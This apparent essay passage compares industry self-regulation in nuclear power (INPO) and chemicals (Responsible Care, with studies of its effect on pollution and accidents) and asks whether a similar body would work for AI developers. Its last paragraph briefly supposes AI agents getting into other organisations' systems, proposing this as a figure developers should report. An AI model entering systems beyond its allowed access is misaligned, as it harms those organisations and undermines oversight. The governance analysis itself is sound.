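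INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the regulator's. Every plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the two bodies now depend on each other's work. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and a former NRC official told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the regulator had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Plant owners also earn more when their reactors keep running, so they have a reason to improve reliability even without pressure from anyone.

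Both INPO and the NRC failed to prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had, over years, eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held in the hot, pressurised water. The NRC had asked plants to look for the kind of crack that caused the leak, but it let Davis-Besse run for several weeks past the original inspection deadline. In its own investigation, the company blamed a focus on production.

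INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly to inspectors. This probably helps inspectors find problems, but it also prevented people living near Davis-Besse from seeing INPO's assessment of the plant.

### Responsible Care before outside checks

The chemical industry had a similar problem with its shared reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

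Companies had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes set no performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by the company's chief executive. The association could expel members but never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

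### What King and Lenox measured

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because a federal law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases. The sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the factories.

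A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. They divided the pounds of each chemical that a factory released by the amount that the government treats as a reportable spill, then added up the results:

toxicity-weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable pounds)

The reportable amount is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, so these two amounts count equally.

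Large factories usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year and type of product, King and Lenox estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. They scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that figure, and combined the scores for each company. They counted a company as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

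Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members began cutting theirs faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

King and Lenox were cautious about their finding that members did worse. It was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. That test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little data. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully, or have already made the easiest cuts. King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had not made members improve faster.

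### What later studies found

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution across all the factories they studied was falling by about 4% a year. To account for possible differences between members and other companies that affect pollution, they used factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly change how much a factory pollutes.

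*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 factories, a fall of 69%. A simpler comparison of similar factories also found fewer accidents among members, but the difference was much smaller, at 0.66 per 100 factories.

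The difference may exist because an explosion stops production and makes the news, while routine pollution usually does neither. King and Lenox argued that the industry set up Responsible Care to protect its reputation, and an accident threatens that reputation more than a steady release of chemicals that few people notice.

The association replaced its codes in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had responded constructively to the study and that its reforms seemed to be working. He partly relied on a 2005 article, which was too early to measure the effect of compulsory certification.

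Studies with data up to 2010 are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 factories. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The studies may have missed a small benefit, but certification did not transform the industry.

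The likely explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not whether it polluted less. An AI company could pass a similar audit by showing that it has a safety framework and a testing team, even if its tests are poor.

### Free riders and weak members

When companies share a reputation, each is tempted to let the others pay for safety, which is called free-riding. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $10 million and, by making a scandal less likely, is worth $2 million to each of the industry's 20 companies. Together they gain $40 million, but the company that pays gets back only $2 million, so it is $8 million better off doing nothing. If its insurer would charge it $9 million more for skipping the measure, paying for the measure becomes cheaper.

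Free riders can stay outside a programme and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. Companies with poor records may instead join because they have the most to gain from looking responsible. Economists call this adverse selection, and it fits the finding that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After joining, a company may do even less because the public assumes it is careful.

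Inspection and the threat of exclusion can limit both problems, as another part of the chemical industry shows. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002) describes how chemical distributors set up their own programme in 1991. Their association required outside checks and expelled about a dozen companies that refused them. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, since the big chemical makers that supplied them wanted proof that distributors handled dangerous products safely.

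| | INPO | Chemical makers, around 2000 | Chemical distributors, around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and people from other plants | Members themselves, with an optional review by industry managers and outsiders | An outside firm |
| What they check | How well the plant performs | Whether management systems exist | Whether management practices are in place |
| Strongest known step | Giving the regulator its findings | Urging slow members to do more | Ending memberships |
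| Outside pressure | Regulator and insurer | Mostly public opinion | Suppliers |

Nash pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' stricter rules led to better results. An association that expels a company loses that company's fees and any influence over it. Expulsion works best when the company needs its membership to get insurance or supplies.

### Would an INPO for AI work?

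Several researchers think AI companies should borrow from the nuclear industry. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary programmes can use AI companies' expertise to reduce risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such comparisons, describes the work on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic".

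Trout argues that AI companies are hostages of each other too, because a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. Even well-meaning companies can cause such a disaster if each decides alone. Suppose ten companies could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checking each other's judgement could lower that risk.

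The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, but its members do not inspect each other. Trout says the Forum has "a very long way to go" to match INPO. Trout proposes that governments require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that the developers would own together and that would oversee their safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

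Nuclear history only partly supports this idea. Plant operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and from 1975 they also had to help pay for a major accident at any other company's plant. But they would have owed this money only after an accident, and the shared liability was not enough to make them inspect each other. They created INPO and their mutual insurer only after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

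Competition weakens the comparison with AI. King and Lenox noted that regulation had limited competition between nuclear companies. An engineer from Ohio who inspects a plant in Georgia learns little that would win her employer customers. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, but AI companies would have far more reason to break such a rule, because an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model could learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. AI companies could avoid the problem by using outside inspectors, as the chemical distributors did.

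AI also changes much faster. A reactor that inspectors visit in spring will be almost the same in autumn, but an AI company may have replaced its model by then. Inspectors could examine the company's procedures, which change less often, but they would also need to repeat some of its tests on its latest model, because certifying procedures did little for the chemical industry.

They would also have less agreement about what to look for. Engineers broadly know how a reactor melts down, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which defends the comparison between reactor accidents and AI disasters, concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic risks from AI can seem unclear. It also cites critics who object that nuclear weapons involve physical constraints and central control that AI lacks. The paper answers that its comparison is with power stations, not weapons. This addresses only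 part of the objection, because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied and downloaded.

An AI developer would also lose less by leaving an industry programme. A nuclear company in conflict with INPO risks losing its insurance and drawing the attention of a regulator that can close its plant. An AI company needs no licence to operate, and an industry body has no power over a foreign developer that never joined. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four settings for governing AI, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Its definition of that setting excludes industry groups that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which it says could do better.

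After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for oil companies. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

INPO now faces conditions more like those in AI. Several start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor have been reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the E&E News report. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Ho Nieh of the NRC has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If start-ups stay out while the regulator cuts back inspections, INPO will have less influence over the companies with the least experience of running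 reactors.

AI also lacks the data that made the chemical studies possible. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same chemicals every year. The scores of AI pledge signers, however, depend on what each company chooses to publish. To allow similar studies of AI, a government could require every large developer, whether or not it has signed a pledge, to report a few comparable figures, such as how often its agents got into other organisations' systems and how long the developer took to notice.
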